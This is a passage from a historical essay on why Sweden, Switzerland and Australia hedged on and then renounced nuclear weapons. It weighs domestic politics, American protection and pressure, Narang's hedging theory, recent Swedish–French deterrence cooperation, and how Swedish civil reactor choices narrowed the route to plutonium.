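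Leah and Lyon criticize Hymans's account for tracing "neat linear phases", in which one national identity replaces another. They find three outlooks that have coexisted for decades. "Menzians" trust responsible great powers to keep order with nuclear weapons, "Gortonians" want Australia to control its own deterrent, and "disarmers" think no country should have nuclear weapons. Their evidence comes from parliamentary debates and government strategy papers. They do not try to explain particular decisions, so their account complements Hymans's more than it replaces it.

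Their objection is fair. The 1976 strategy paper stated that Australia did not need a bomb, but still called for the time needed to build one to keep pace with developments in other countries. Gorton's outlook no longer prevailed in the cabinet, but it persisted in the Defence Department. Hymans is probably better at explaining what each prime minister wanted, and Walsh at explaining why Gorton could not get it.

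The scientists' influence is easy to overstate. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty 1945-1974*, a review of the official documents, the former diplomat Richard Broinowski argues that Baxter and Titterton manipulated ignorant ministers, and that External Affairs lacked the expertise and weight to compete. Baxter did help to delay the treaty, but External Affairs eventually got the treaty it wanted. He was much less successful at getting things built, even with a sympathetic prime minister. He failed to get his plutonium plant in 1958, his power reactor in 1966, the CANDU in 1970 or the enrichment plant in 1972.

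### Where was the public?

No Australian movement did what the women's federation did in Sweden. Hymans describes public opinion on nuclear weapons as dormant until 1973 and judges that electoral politics had "at most indirect" effects on Australian nuclear policy. Some political pressure favored the bomb. In the 1964 Senate campaign, the parliamentary leader of the Democratic Labor Party, a small anti-communist breakaway from Labor, called for an Australian deterrent.

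In a 1981 poll, slightly more than a third of Australians favored having nuclear weapons, about the same share as in a poll a decade earlier, according to an article that the Nautilus Institute quotes. A majority may never have wanted the bomb, but support did not collapse as it had in Sweden. Australia renounced nuclear weapons between the two polls, so a change in public opinion was probably not the reason.

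An election still determined when Australia joined the treaty. McMahon had left it unratified for 21 months, and voters replaced his government with a Labor one that had promised to ratify. But they chose Labor mostly for other reasons. Hymans attributes its victory to the economy, a tired coalition and the Vietnam War.

Labor and the unions began to object to French nuclear testing early in 1972, but the large protests came after ratification. In May 1973 France announced a new series of atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and Australian unions boycotted French goods and shipping. Whitlam took up the cause uneasily. He told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the tests were building support for a nuclear-free South Pacific, an idea he considered "gimmicky". By then the public was pressing the government to oppose French bombs rather than Australian ones.

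## American protection and pressure as the explanation

Sweden, Switzerland and Australia had very different debates about the bomb, yet all three signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty between August 1968 and February 1970. Explaining this by domestic politics requires a separate account for each country, but the United States was a factor common to all three. It had drafted the treaty with the Soviet Union, sold all three countries weapons or nuclear technology, and was the power most likely to help them in a war with a communist state.

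American influence could have worked through protection, pressure or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that expects a nuclear power to defend it has less need of its own bomb. Threats, or conditions on the sale of weapons and reactors, make building a bomb less attractive. A treaty that also binds a country's rivals removes one reason to arm.

Timing helps distinguish these explanations. If protection mattered most, interest in the bomb should have fallen when the protector seemed reliable and risen when it did not. If pressure mattered most, policy should have changed after a threat or a new condition. Governments that wanted reassurance about their neighbors should have waited for those neighbors to join the treaty.

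### An American plan to help Sweden

The best evidence for protection is a secret American document from 1960. President Eisenhower approved the National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia (Denmark, Norway and Sweden)* that April, but only after the council had removed a paragraph about defending Sweden against Soviet attack. The State Department studied the question further, and in November Eisenhower approved a more cautious version. If the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States would be prepared to come to its aid "as part of a NATO or UN response". In a general war, it would help Sweden resist, provided this did not compromise its commitments to NATO.

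This was much weaker than a security guarantee. The council agreed that the sentence about an attack on Sweden alone was a basis for American planning, not NATO planning. The passage contained no promise to use nuclear weapons on Sweden's behalf. President Kennedy rescinded the whole document in May 1962, though that does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind about Sweden. The Swedish government's Commission on Neutrality Policy reported in *Had There Been a War* (1994) that it had found no sign of a later American policy paper on Scandinavia from the 1960s. According to Jonter, there is no evidence that the Americans ever told the Swedish government what they intended.

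Swedish officers nevertheless came to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered their country. Jonter thinks this made it easier for them, and for the Conservative Party, to give up the bomb. The officers had some grounds for their belief, since the 1960 policy called for discreet liaison with the Swedish military, and Sweden had made some preparations for receiving Western help by the mid-1950s.

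A defense committee appointed in 1965 used similar reasoning when it recommended against acquiring nuclear weapons. It argued that anyone planning to attack Sweden would have to take a nuclear response into account, even though Sweden had no such weapons. According to the Commission on Neutrality Policy's summary, this placed Sweden under the nuclear umbrella in much the same way as its neighbors, including NATO members Denmark and Norway.

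Belief in American protection explains Swedish policy in the 1960s better than in the 1950s. In the 1954 report that called for a Swedish bomb, Nils Swedlund, the commander-in-chief, wrote that Sweden could not hold off a great power for long without outside help. The only rapid help he expected was Western strategic bombing. A memorandum for the 1955 defense committee listed atomic strikes on an invasion fleet among the ways the West might assist, although it described direct help as unlikely at the start of a major war. The military was therefore already counting on Western help, some of it nuclear, when it asked for its own bomb.

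Tage Erlander's doubts also came too early for American protection to have caused them, since they date from 1957, three years before Eisenhower approved the passage on Sweden. Protection probably helps to explain why the bomb's supporters gave up with so little resistance, but not why the government had hesitated.

### Missiles for Sweden

The United States had more obvious leverage through the weapons it sold. In 1948 American policy was to show displeasure at Swedish neutrality and to put Swedish requests for arms behind those of countries that had agreed to cooperate. By 1952 the United States had accepted that Sweden would stay outside NATO, and it let Sweden buy military equipment. Under the 1960 policy, American officials could also sell Sweden modern weapons or license Swedish firms to make them, but they were to provide no nuclear warheads and to discourage Sweden from building its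 own.

Sweden wanted American weapons. In the 1959 budget year it ordered 2,000 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles for $10.2 million, and that December it asked about buying or manufacturing several other types. Jonter argues that dependence on this technology narrowed Sweden's choices and helped American leaders persuade it to forgo nuclear weapons. He does not describe a specific threat to cut off supplies, and the Americans may not have needed to make one.

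The National Security Council also expected that a Swedish bomb program without foreign help would be slow and expensive, and could take money from modernizing the existing forces. Swedish officers came to fear the same thing in the early 1960s. The United States offered them better conventional weapons, so they had more to lose by pursuing a bomb.

The United States opposed a Swedish bomb even though it might have benefited from one. Denmark and Norway refused to accept American warheads on their soil, and the council thought a nuclear-armed Sweden might encourage them to reconsider. But American officials feared that if a peaceful democracy like Sweden acquired the bomb, many other countries would follow.

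### Switzerland, its suppliers and West Germany

American protection is a weak explanation for Switzerland. Benno Zogg's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama mentions no comparable American plan to help the country. Switzerland bordered three NATO members, and the Soviet Union regarded its defense as largely part of NATO strategy. But Swiss supporters of the bomb argued that a neutral country, having no allies, could not rely on anyone else's weapons.

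Outside pressure is easier to find, and Swiss officials anticipated it from the beginning. In 1946 Karl Kobelt, the defense minister, assured parliament that Switzerland was not planning nuclear weapons, a claim hard to reconcile with his secret instructions to the new study commission. Stussi-Lauterburg, in the copy of his history on the Nuclear Weapon Archive website, judges that admitting a military aim would have brought "irresistible political pressure from abroad". At that stage, fear of foreign reactions led the government to hide its interest in the bomb rather than give it up.

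By the 1960s the Americans were attaching conditions to what they sold. Tudda's *Reconciling Neutrality and Reality* describes a dispute from the spring of 1963 over tritium, a form of hydrogen that can boost the power of a nuclear weapon but also has harmless uses. Two Swiss companies had asked for it, apparently 10,001 curies each, which together just exceeded the American limit of 20,000. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted its own staff to visit Swiss facilities. Reinhold Steiner, the Swiss science attaché in Washington, replied that his government would rather stay below the limit than accept special safeguards. The commission approved the sale at the end of May, on his personal assurance that Switzerland would accept the American right to inspect.

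The Soviet Union also complained about Switzerland. In December 1964 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, raised the matter with Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state. The Soviets argued that the Swiss had refused to renounce nuclear weapons even after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and so might turn peaceful technology to military use.

The Americans continued nuclear cooperation with Switzerland. When the two governments negotiated a new agreement in 1965, the Swiss wanted access to nuclear materials for thirty years rather than five to seven. The State Department official handling the talks recommended agreeing, and the Swiss seemed willing to accept strong checks on private firms in return. The agreement made Switzerland's plans for nuclear electricity depend on staying within American rules.

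In 1965 Canada backed out of a contract to deliver uranium to Switzerland and France abandoned negotiations, because both insisted that the Swiss government declare the material was for civilian use only. According to Zogg, the foreign ministry had been expecting American penalties since the test ban, and the superpowers increasingly hinted that countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty might have trouble buying uranium and power plants. Swiss industry and the energy ministry came to support the treaty partly for this reason.

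These pressures help to explain why Switzerland signed in 1969, but they explain less about the cutback of June 1964, when the uranium deals had not yet collapsed and the tritium dispute had ended with a sale.

The Swiss also watched what other countries did. In a 1967 memorandum to other governments, Switzerland made its support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty depend on enough states joining. West Germany mattered especially, because it was a large neighbor with the industry to build a bomb and the Soviet Union was determined to stop it. In June 1968 the Swiss ambassador in Moscow warned that Switzerland might appear to be tying its decision to West Germany's, and so helping the Germans to delay. Switzerland signed one day before West Germany. It ratified in 1977, after West Germany in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

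This caution fits the idea that governments wanted to see their rivals bound first, but Switzerland did not always act as that idea predicts. According to one government lawyer, Swiss abstention depended on only three powers having nuclear weapons. France became the fourth with its 1960 test, yet the Federal Council still refused to let the military approach suppliers.

### Australia's alliance and the timing of its decisions

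Unlike Sweden and Switzerland, Australia had a defence treaty with the United States. Under the ANZUS treaty of 1951, Australia, New Zealand and the United States each agreed to act against the common danger if one of them came under attack in the Pacific. The treaty does not mention nuclear weapons. Walsh points out that all of Australia's moves toward a nuclear option came after it had joined ANZUS. This counts against the view that an alliance makes a national bomb unnecessary, since on that view Australia should have been the least interested of the three countries.

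The alliance even gave Australian officers an argument for the bomb. They thought Australia would have less status and influence in ANZUS and SEATO, the Southeast Asian defense pact, if its forces could not use the same weapons as its partners. They also saw the United States stationing tactical nuclear weapons in Europe and several NATO members asking for greater access to them, which made it seem that any modern military would soon have such weapons.

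The timing of Australia's decisions, which Walsh stresses, is also hard to explain by American protection. Australia made some of its most persistent attempts to get nuclear weapons in its safest years, from 1956 to 1961, and it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the United States was leaving Vietnam.

This is strong evidence against the simple view that countries seek the bomb when they are in danger. It is weaker evidence against the view that they seek it when they lose confidence in an ally. Buying British weapons in the 1950s would have tied Australia more closely to a protector, whereas its interest in making its own grew after 1964, as its protectors seemed to be leaving. John Gorton said in 1968 that he expected a major American retreat from Asia and that Australia might need to defend itself as Israel did. His years in office fit an explanation based on protection better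 than any other period.

The end of Walsh's period is also debatable. By January 1973, when Australia ratified, President Nixon had visited Beijing and the new Labor government had recognized communist China. Australia had fewer allied troops nearby than in 1960, but its government was less afraid of China. Whether its position had become worse depends on which change counts for more.

American pressure does not explain the timing of Australia's signature well. Rusk could not persuade Gorton to support the treaty in April 1968, when the Johnson administration was campaigning for it. Nixon took office in January 1969, and the next month his administration instructed officials in a decision memorandum not to press other countries, particularly West Germany, to join. Gorton signed a year later. If anything, fear of outside control had encouraged Australia to preserve the option of building nuclear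 weapons. In April 1967 the minister for national development restricted uranium exports and argued that Australia needed the uranium to pursue a military option without interference from foreign suppliers.

The example of other countries probably had more effect than American pressure. In 1958 the Defence Committee had named Japan as a country that would soon be able to make nuclear weapons, and Japan and West Germany had both been critical of the treaty. Japan signed on 3 February 1970, and Gorton announced Australia's decision on 19 February, though Walsh puts the gap at a week. Gorton cited the Japanese and German signatures and, like both countries, attached reservations to Australia's. Walsh finds this explanation more persuasive, though far from conclusive.

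The limits that the Non-Proliferation Treaty placed on other countries cannot explain why Australia ratified it. Australia ratified more than two years before West Germany and more than three years before Japan. China, the country Australians feared most, did not join until 1992, and India never has. The treaty also left Sweden and Switzerland exposed to their most likely enemy, the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons and kept them.

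### What alliances can and cannot do

In *Atomic Assurance* (2018), the political scientist Alexander Lanoszka examines how the United States tried to stop its allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. Paul van Hooft summarizes the argument in a review, *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo Roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka*, on the website of the Dutch research institute HCSS. Lanoszka argues that a treaty may not be enough to reassure an ally, because the ally must believe that the United States would risk its own cities to defend it. American troops stationed nearby make that more believable. In 1956, an unsubstantiated newspaper report that the United States would withdraw forces prompted Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, to start talks with France and Italy about a joint nuclear program.

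Lanoszka also thinks American threats matter less than people assume. Economic or technological dependence works better, and it is easier to deter an ally from starting a program than to make it stop one.

The theory does not fully fit Sweden and Switzerland, which had no alliance with the United States and no American troops, but the part about dependence fits them well. Sweden relied on American missiles, Switzerland wanted American nuclear materials, and cheap American reactor fuel attracted the electricity industries of both. Neither country had gone beyond research and planning on the weapons themselves, so the United States did not have to close down a working bomb factory.

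Australia was a US ally, but this explanation fits it less well. Lanoszka attributes the Australian and Norwegian cases mainly to domestic politics, even though his subject is the influence of alliances. His view agrees with the evidence that Gorton's own ministers and officials did more to stop him than Washington did.

Van Hooft's main criticism is that the theory may apply only to the United States. He adds that in most of Lanoszka's cases several causes favored restraint, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The same is true of Sweden, where by 1965 the prime minister, the public, the competing armed services and the Americans all had reasons to oppose a bomb. American policy probably helped Sweden keep to a course it was already taking. It probably had more influence in Switzerland, because the government was still undecided about the treaty when the threat to its uranium supply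 became clear.

### American protection in doubt, 2025–26

If American protection kept these countries from seeking the bomb, doubts about that protection should revive their interest. Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, gaining the formal guarantee it had lacked during the Cold War. Within two years, people in the Nordic countries were seriously discussing a nuclear weapon of their own. In February 2026 the Finnish defense blog Corporal Frisk attributed the sudden interest to the "increasingly aggressive stance" of the American administration.

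The blogger thought Sweden could probably build a bomb faster than any other European country without one, partly because of its Cold War research. But Sweden would first have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and so would any member that openly helped it. The cost would also be high. Britain spends about €3.5 billion a year running its nuclear force, and is paying far more to modernize it. If Sweden spent 3.5 percent of its national income on defense, about €25 billion a year, running costs on the British scale would take 14 percent of that, before any development costs. The blogger considered French protection simpler and faster.

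Sweden and France deepened their military cooperation when President Emmanuel Macron visited Sweden on 31 August 2026, according to *Sverige och Frankrike fördjupar försvarssamarbetet* (Regeringskansliet, 2026), a Swedish government press release. In March, Macron had announced a new French doctrine that allows partner countries to take part in nuclear exercises, according to the Russian state news site Vesti.

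In November, France and Sweden held their first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise. They used no nuclear weapons, and their defense ministries said the exercise was not directed at any country (Ruitenberg, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, 2026). Pål Jonson, the Swedish defense minister, planned to meet his French counterpart in Paris on 8 December (Regeringskansliet, *Försvarssamarbetet med Frankrike i fokus när försvarsminister Pål Jonson besöker Paris*, 2026).

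Sergei Belyaev, the Russian ambassador in Stockholm, predicted in August that exercises would come first and that France might later station aircraft or missiles in Sweden to carry its nuclear weapons. He was right about the exercise, but he had an interest in making the cooperation sound threatening.

So far, Sweden has responded to doubts about American protection by seeking help from France, which supports the view that protection matters. This response does not show that Sweden would build a bomb if it lost American protection. Sweden is still in NATO and now has France as a partner, so it has not had to face that choice.

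Australia's plan to buy American nuclear-powered submarines has made it more dependent on the United States for military technology. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the country's earlier debate over nuclear weapons to judge how serious a new one might be. Australia came close to pursuing a bomb when it had a security motive, the necessary industry, a committed leader and supporters inside the government. According to the article, only one of these conditions exists today, presumably the security motive. But the article warns that a settled policy can be reversed if a worsening outlook coincides with political change at home and a leader who wants a different policy, as happened when Gorton took office.

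## Whether postponing the decision amounted to abandoning the bomb

For most of this period, all three governments avoided a final decision. Sweden made postponement its official policy, the Swiss Federal Council repeated for years that the question was open, and Australia's John Gorton signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty without intending to ratify it. If domestic politics stopped these programs, opponents of the bomb may have won through these delays. But a government that wanted a bomb and could not yet build one would also have put off the decision while its scientists worked.

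Postponing the decision probably did restrain the Swedish government, even though it also brought Sweden technically closer to a weapon. Switzerland made bolder statements than Sweden but did far less work, so postponement had less to restrain or hide.

### The Swedish choice of 1958

In February 1956 the Swedish Social Democrats put off their decision until 1958. By then, Jonter writes, scientists were confident that Sweden could build a bomb. Tage Erlander could no longer argue that the government knew too little to decide. But his party was still split, and he had privately come close to opposing the bomb.

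The government prepared a "device program" of research in case the Riksdag chose to acquire nuclear weapons, and a "protection program," covering civil defense and other countries' nuclear capabilities, in case it chose not to. The government recommended the protection program, but said it was too early to make a final decision. Sweden thus adopted the research program meant for a country without nuclear weapons, while officially leaving open whether to acquire them.

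In July 1958 the Riksdag gave FOA more money for protection research. The Liberal and Centre parties agreed that a decision would be premature. The Conservatives said they wanted tactical nuclear weapons but would not press for a final decision yet.

That December, Erlander announced a Social Democratic committee on the question, with himself as chair and members from both sides. It finished at the end of 1959 and concluded that the Riksdag could wait until at least the mid-1960s to decide. The members expected international developments to show by then whether Sweden could be safe without nuclear arms. Defense research would continue, but FOA was to do no research aimed directly at making the manufacture of nuclear weapons possible.

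This limit depended more on the purpose of the research than on its content. An engineer designing a shelter needs to know how much blast and radiation a bomb of a given size produces, and so does someone designing the bomb. The committee had trouble drawing the boundary. Jonter concludes that protection research served in practice as a cover for technical preparations, which would have let Sweden move quickly to weapons design if the policy changed.

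The limit still had some value for opponents of the bomb. FOA could study a great deal under the heading of protection, but a government that wanted to start production would have had to go back to the Riksdag and openly ask for approval.

### From freedom of action to the treaty

The policy of freedom of action lasted for twelve and a half years, from the party's decision in February 1956 to Sweden's signature of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968, but its meaning changed during that time. In 1956 Erlander still favored the bomb, so the delay left both outcomes possible. By 1963, according to Jonter's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama, the whole Social Democratic leadership supported a disarmament policy meant to replace the nuclear option. Yet when the party leaders met that August to discuss the test ban treaty, Torsten Nilsson, the foreign minister, still presented freedom of action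 as a valid policy. He was speaking partly to people who had not given up on a Swedish bomb, and the phrase made it easier for them to accept the test ban.

The government came close to publicly rejecting nuclear weapons on 22 May 1968, when it told the Riksdag in a defense bill that acquiring them was not in Sweden's interest. Even then it left what Jonter calls a back door, saying that Sweden might have to reconsider if nuclear weapons eventually became a normal part of small countries' armed forces.

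Some members of the Riksdag also wanted to attach a deadline to the treaty. During the ratification debate in December 1969, the Liberal Hans Lindblad proposed that Sweden withdraw unless the nuclear powers clarified their disarmament plans at the first review conference, due five years after the treaty took effect. The Conservatives had a motion with the same aim. The Riksdag rejected both, and Sweden ratified the treaty the next month.

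### The Swiss question stays open

On 11 July 1958, the same month as the Swedish vote, the Swiss Federal Council declared that the army "must be given the most effective weapons", including nuclear weapons, to preserve the country's independence and neutrality. The next day the *New York Times* reported that the Swiss would seek nuclear weapons.

The declaration was less decisive than it sounded. The Federal Council told the Military Department to continue studying the subject and report back "at a suitable time", according to Stussi-Lauterburg. The minutes that Benno Zogg cites in his chapter for Lottaz and Iwama show ministers discussing the question in detail for the first time. They agreed that Switzerland would use such weapons only defensively and in an emergency. They thought parliament should be involved, although they expected opposition there, and they knew the feasibility of the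 idea was still under study.

Later statements were more cautious. In June 1960 the government told parliament that Switzerland could neither buy nor make nuclear weapons at present, but that this was no reason to give up the idea. In July 1961 it wrote that the question "remains open". In its defense concept of June 1966, it said Switzerland would have to decide only if nuclear weapons spread further.

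The government never withdrew the aim it had announced in 1958, even after it cut the planning to one specialist in 1964. Stussi-Lauterburg calls this a contradiction, and ministers were in no hurry to resolve it. In October 1965 they agreed that civil nuclear energy had clear priority. In January 1966 they approved further work but transferred the lead from the military to the department responsible for transport and energy.

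### A threshold state on paper

In April 1969, seven months before Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its Military Department set up the Working Committee for Nuclear Issues to preserve enough expertise for the country to count as a threshold state. The committee was a precaution in case the treaty failed, particularly if West Germany acquired nuclear weapons.

Zogg writes that Switzerland fully abandoned the nuclear option in its defense policy of 1973. That date is too early if hedging counts as keeping the option. In 1977, the year Switzerland ratified the treaty, the committee received a slightly revised mandate. The paper that guided its work from then on recommended every measure the treaty allowed that would help secure threshold status for the long term.

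But the committee had little to work with. In the 1970s Johann Jakob Vischer, the chief of the General Staff, judged that shutting down the heavy-water reactor Diorit would do no military harm, though the reactor had been a way to train suitable specialists. He wanted to concentrate on enrichment instead, but saw no clear sign that the government wanted Switzerland to be a threshold power. In 1979 his successor, Hans Senn, told the committee to keep updating a technical study of Switzerland's rise to threshold status, which suggests that the country had not yet reached it.

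The committee's discussions of uranium are the clearest sign of how little it was doing. Its members discussed several times how Switzerland might buy natural uranium and store it as a precaution, but none of them pointed out that the state already had five and a half tons in a powder factory at Wimmis. The Federal Council put this stock under international control in August 1981.

On the last day of 1985, the committee's chairman, Gérard de Loës, asked the defense minister to have the government confirm that Switzerland still wanted to be a threshold state. De Loës was disappointed that the minister was reserved. The members eventually voted, with one abstention, to request the committee's dissolution, and the government closed the file in November 1988.

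The committee's long existence is therefore weak evidence that Switzerland was secretly approaching a bomb. The most serious planning took place before the cutback of 1964. For most of the period after that, postponement meant that a few officials kept studying an option that ministers did not want to pursue but saw no need to renounce.

### Narang's hard hedgers

Political scientists treat postponing the decision as a form of hedging. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite asks why the dozens of nuclear powers that people feared in the 1960s never appeared, and gives most of the credit to a political climate that the United States created. He also identifies hedging as a strategy, which his publisher describes as "lying between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback". On this view, a country can hedge for years without moving toward either one.

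The political scientist Vipin Narang explains which countries end up there. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts hedging as one of four ways to pursue the bomb. In his later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, he divides hedging into three types and arranges all the strategies in a decision tree. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book for the journal *Arms Control Today*, goes through the questions in order:

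1. Does the state face a severe security threat? If not, it develops useful technology and leaves the matter there ("technical hedging").
2. If it does, has a great power formally promised to protect it? If so, it shortens the time it would need to build a bomb, in case the promise fails ("insurance hedging"). Japan is the main example.
3. If it has no protector, is there a domestic consensus for acquiring nuclear weapons? If not, the state becomes a "hard hedger". It stops just short of a decision to build, and makes clear that it has not ruled one out.
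4. If there is a consensus, could other countries stop the program by force or economic pressure? A state strong enough to ignore them builds the bomb openly and as fast as it can ("sprinting").
5. If others could stop it, will a major power shield the program for reasons of its own? If so, the state proceeds under that protection ("sheltered pursuit"). If not, it has to build in secret ("hiding").

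MIT's summary of the book, *A look at how countries go nuclear*, and Switzer's (2024) review, also titled *Seeking The Bomb*, both treat Sweden and Switzerland as the standard examples of hard hedgers. Both countries feared the Soviet Union and neither belonged to NATO, so their policy depended on the third question. Switzer attributes their restraint to ambivalence about whether a bomb would deter an attack or make their position less stable, rather than to technical trouble or foreign interference.

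Narang's theory fits Sweden in the late 1950s very well. As he would expect, a divided governing party kept the research going and refused to decide. The theory fits less well in three respects.

Switzer objects that a signed pact matters less than whether a state believes its protector will act. Sweden had no pact, but by the 1960s its officers believed the American nuclear umbrella covered their country. If those officers were making the decision, Sweden would by then look more like an insurance hedger.

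Also, hard hedgers in Narang's scheme are supposed to be waiting only for agreement at home. The Swedish committee of 1959 wanted to see how the world developed, and in 1966 the Swiss government tied its decision to the further spread of nuclear weapons. These conditions may have been convenient excuses for governments that could not agree, but stated conditions of this kind distinguish insurance hedging from hard hedging.

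The bigger problem is that the theory is better at explaining why a state waits than why it stops waiting. Sweden lacked a consensus for the bomb in 1956, when the governing party was split, and also in 1968, when nobody in the Riksdag argued for acquiring one. The theory's third question, about consensus, therefore has the same answer in both years, yet Sweden kept its option in 1956 and signed it away in 1968. To account for the difference, Narang would need to explain how opinion among parties and leaders changes. Switzer reports that Narang admits he has no general theory of this.

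### Was a consensus really missing?

Shaw also questions Narang's suggestion that a lack of domestic consensus, and not only American protection, might keep Japan from building the bomb. Shaw calls the idea intriguing but notes that it "has never been demonstrated".

The same doubt applies to any hard hedger. If the only evidence that a country lacked a consensus is that it did not build a bomb, the explanation is circular. The explanation requires separate evidence of disagreement, preferably from before the outcome was known.

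Sweden passes this test easily. The Social Democrats were openly quarreling over the bomb twelve years before Sweden signed the treaty, so there is no need to infer the split from the absence of a weapon.

The Swiss evidence is more mixed. Zogg describes broad agreement in 1958 among the army and all parties except those on the left that nuclear weapons might have a place in Swiss defense. Two-thirds of voters later refused to ban them. If that counts as a consensus, Narang's theory predicts that Switzerland would have started a secret program, which it did not. The Swiss had probably agreed only on keeping the option, not on building a weapon, since ministers repeatedly turned down officers who wanted to go further. But those refusals are part of the outcome the theory is meant to explain, so they are poor evidence for it.

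Shaw also objects that Narang studied only countries that had considered the bomb, which leaves out most of the world. This limits how far anyone can generalize from Sweden and Switzerland, but it does not affect how well Narang explains those two cases.

### How delay worked against the bomb

Postponement kept the Swedish coalition together because both sides could accept it. Supporters of the bomb got research money and a promise that Sweden could still choose to build it, while opponents got another few years without a weapon. If Erlander had forced a vote in 1956 or 1958, he would have had to defeat part of his own party, whichever side he took.

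This arrangement favored the opponents more than it appeared to. The bomb's supporters eventually had to win a positive decision, while the opponents only had to secure another delay at each deadline, which is much easier to get from a divided party.

The delay also allowed costs and opposition to grow. When the Riksdag voted in July 1958, the air force was not yet worrying publicly about its next fighter and the campaign outside the parties was only starting. By 1965 most Swedes opposed the bomb and the military had stopped pressing for it. Jonter draws the general lesson that building nuclear weapons takes a long time even for a country with its own nuclear industry, and that the more open the country is, the more chance opponents have to organize during that time.

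Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, similarly argues that slow programs give outsiders opportunities to influence the result. According to Shaw, Narang recommends that governments trying to stop a foreign program delay it to allow time for political change and try to break up the consensus behind it. The Swedish government did something similar to its own program, whether or not Erlander intended this in 1956.

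By August 1968, giving up the bomb was a small step, because the government had never decided to build one and had told parliament three months earlier that it did not want one. There had never been a vote on the bomb, so the Conservatives could accept the treaty without admitting that they had lost one.

However, delay does not always lead to restraint. The 1959 committee had said that international developments would decide the question, and in the 1960s those developments happened to favor the bomb's opponents. The superpowers agreed on a test ban and then on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and few other countries acquired nuclear weapons. If West Germany or several small states had built bombs by 1965, the same delay would have left Sweden better prepared to follow them.

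### Did delay bring Sweden closer to a bomb?

There is a serious argument against treating postponement as restraint. Sweden knew much more about nuclear weapons in 1968 than in 1956. It had built heavy-water reactors, and FOA had continued to study weapons design and costs under the name of protection. Officers and Conservatives may have tolerated the lack of a decision because this work was continuing. On this view, the government was moving closer to a bomb while telling its critics that it had not begun to pursue one.

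One way to tell restraint from preparation is to ask how long Sweden would have needed to produce its first weapon after a yes vote, and whether that time was shrinking. FOA's estimates from successive years would be the best evidence, but the gaps that remained in 1968 give a partial answer. Although research had advanced a long way, Sweden had not made several of the large investments needed for production, such as a reprocessing plant. A government using the delay to prepare would probably have started on them, because they would take years to complete.

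Spending on such things would be harder to explain away than research. Levite warns that analysts have often read a wish for nuclear weapons into activity that had other motives. A country may build reactors, for example, simply because it wants electricity. Sweden did have a military motive, but the joint plans of FOA and AB Atomenergi show only what the planners wanted to make possible, and the cabinet might not have approved it.

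If delay was a way to prepare, interest in a decision should have risen as the technical obstacles fell. Scientists were confident by 1958, but the government asked for more time. In the mid-1960s, neither the commander-in-chief nor the government proposed a bomb. Sweden's leaders were less inclined to build one at each deadline, even though the country had become more capable of doing so.

Erlander's own views support the same conclusion. He kept the policy of freedom of action for years after he had privately decided against the bomb, so by then he was not using it to prepare for one. It let him avoid a fight over his decision. But the officers who continued the research could reasonably have understood the policy as permission to stay ready, and a different prime minister could have used what they learned.

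## How civil reactor choices narrowed the route to plutonium

Swedish politicians put off their decision on nuclear weapons until 1968, but the electricity industry had to choose its reactors sooner. In 1965 it began ordering light-water reactors, which would run on American enriched uranium that Sweden could not use for weapons. Military planners had been counting on civil heavy-water reactors for plutonium, so they were losing their expected source three years before Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The industry may have settled the weapons question before the politicians did by choosing reactors based on the price of electricity.

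### Why Sweden chose heavy water

After the war, Swedish politicians and scientists wanted the country to produce its own nuclear fuel. Sweden had some of the largest uranium deposits in the Western world, although the ore was poor. The United States tightly controlled enriched uranium, and a Swedish enrichment plant looked too difficult and expensive. That left natural uranium, as Jonter explains in a 2002 report based on AB Atomenergi's archives. Graphite could have served as the moderator, but a heavy-water reactor needed less uranium.

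FOA saw a military use for such reactors from the beginning. In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, one of its department heads, proposed that Sweden build reactors for energy and get plutonium as a by-product. This reversed the American order, in which civil nuclear power came out of the effort to make plutonium for bombs. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945–1968*, writes that the proposal set the course for the entire Swedish weapons program.

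Under the 1949 agreement between FOA and AB Atomenergi, the company would supply the plutonium and FOA would turn it into metal for weapons. AB Atomenergi had civil reasons for nearly all of its part of the work, since it hoped to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel whether or not Sweden wanted a bomb. The state owned four-sevenths of the company, and 24 Swedish firms owned the rest.

In 1956 the Riksdag approved a program of five or six heavy-water reactors, which became known as "the Swedish way". The Suez crisis that year showed how risky it was to depend on imported oil.

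### What Ågesta and Marviken were for

Ågesta, which started up in July 1963, was a prototype that gave Swedish engineers experience in building and running a power reactor. It supplied 55 megawatts of heat to the Stockholm suburb of Farsta and 10 megawatts of electricity. Its operators could not change the fuel while the reactor was running, a drawback for making weapons plutonium, which requires frequent fuel changes. According to Jonter, AB Atomenergi calculated in 1960 that heat from a reactor refuelled that often would cost more than heat from oil.

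Marviken was a step between Ågesta and the power stations of 400 megawatts or more that planners thought could compete with other sources of electricity. In the original design, operators could change the fuel while the reactor was running, which would have made the electricity cheaper and also suited weapons production.

The designers then changed Marviken to make it a better power station. In 1962 they dropped the original pressurized system for one that boiled the heavy water directly, which saved the cost of heat exchangers. They also wanted to superheat the steam, raising its temperature further to get more electricity. AB Atomenergi thought this too risky with natural uranium, so in 1964 it ordered 40 tons of slightly enriched uranium from Britain, even though the Riksdag had decided that Marviken should use natural uranium.

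### Plutonium for 100 weapons

In 1955 FOA estimated that each tactical weapon would need about 6 kilograms of plutonium. A few months earlier, its estimate had been at least 10 kilograms (Jonter, *Sweden and the Bomb*, 2001). The planned 100 weapons would therefore have needed about 600 kilograms, not counting losses or tests.

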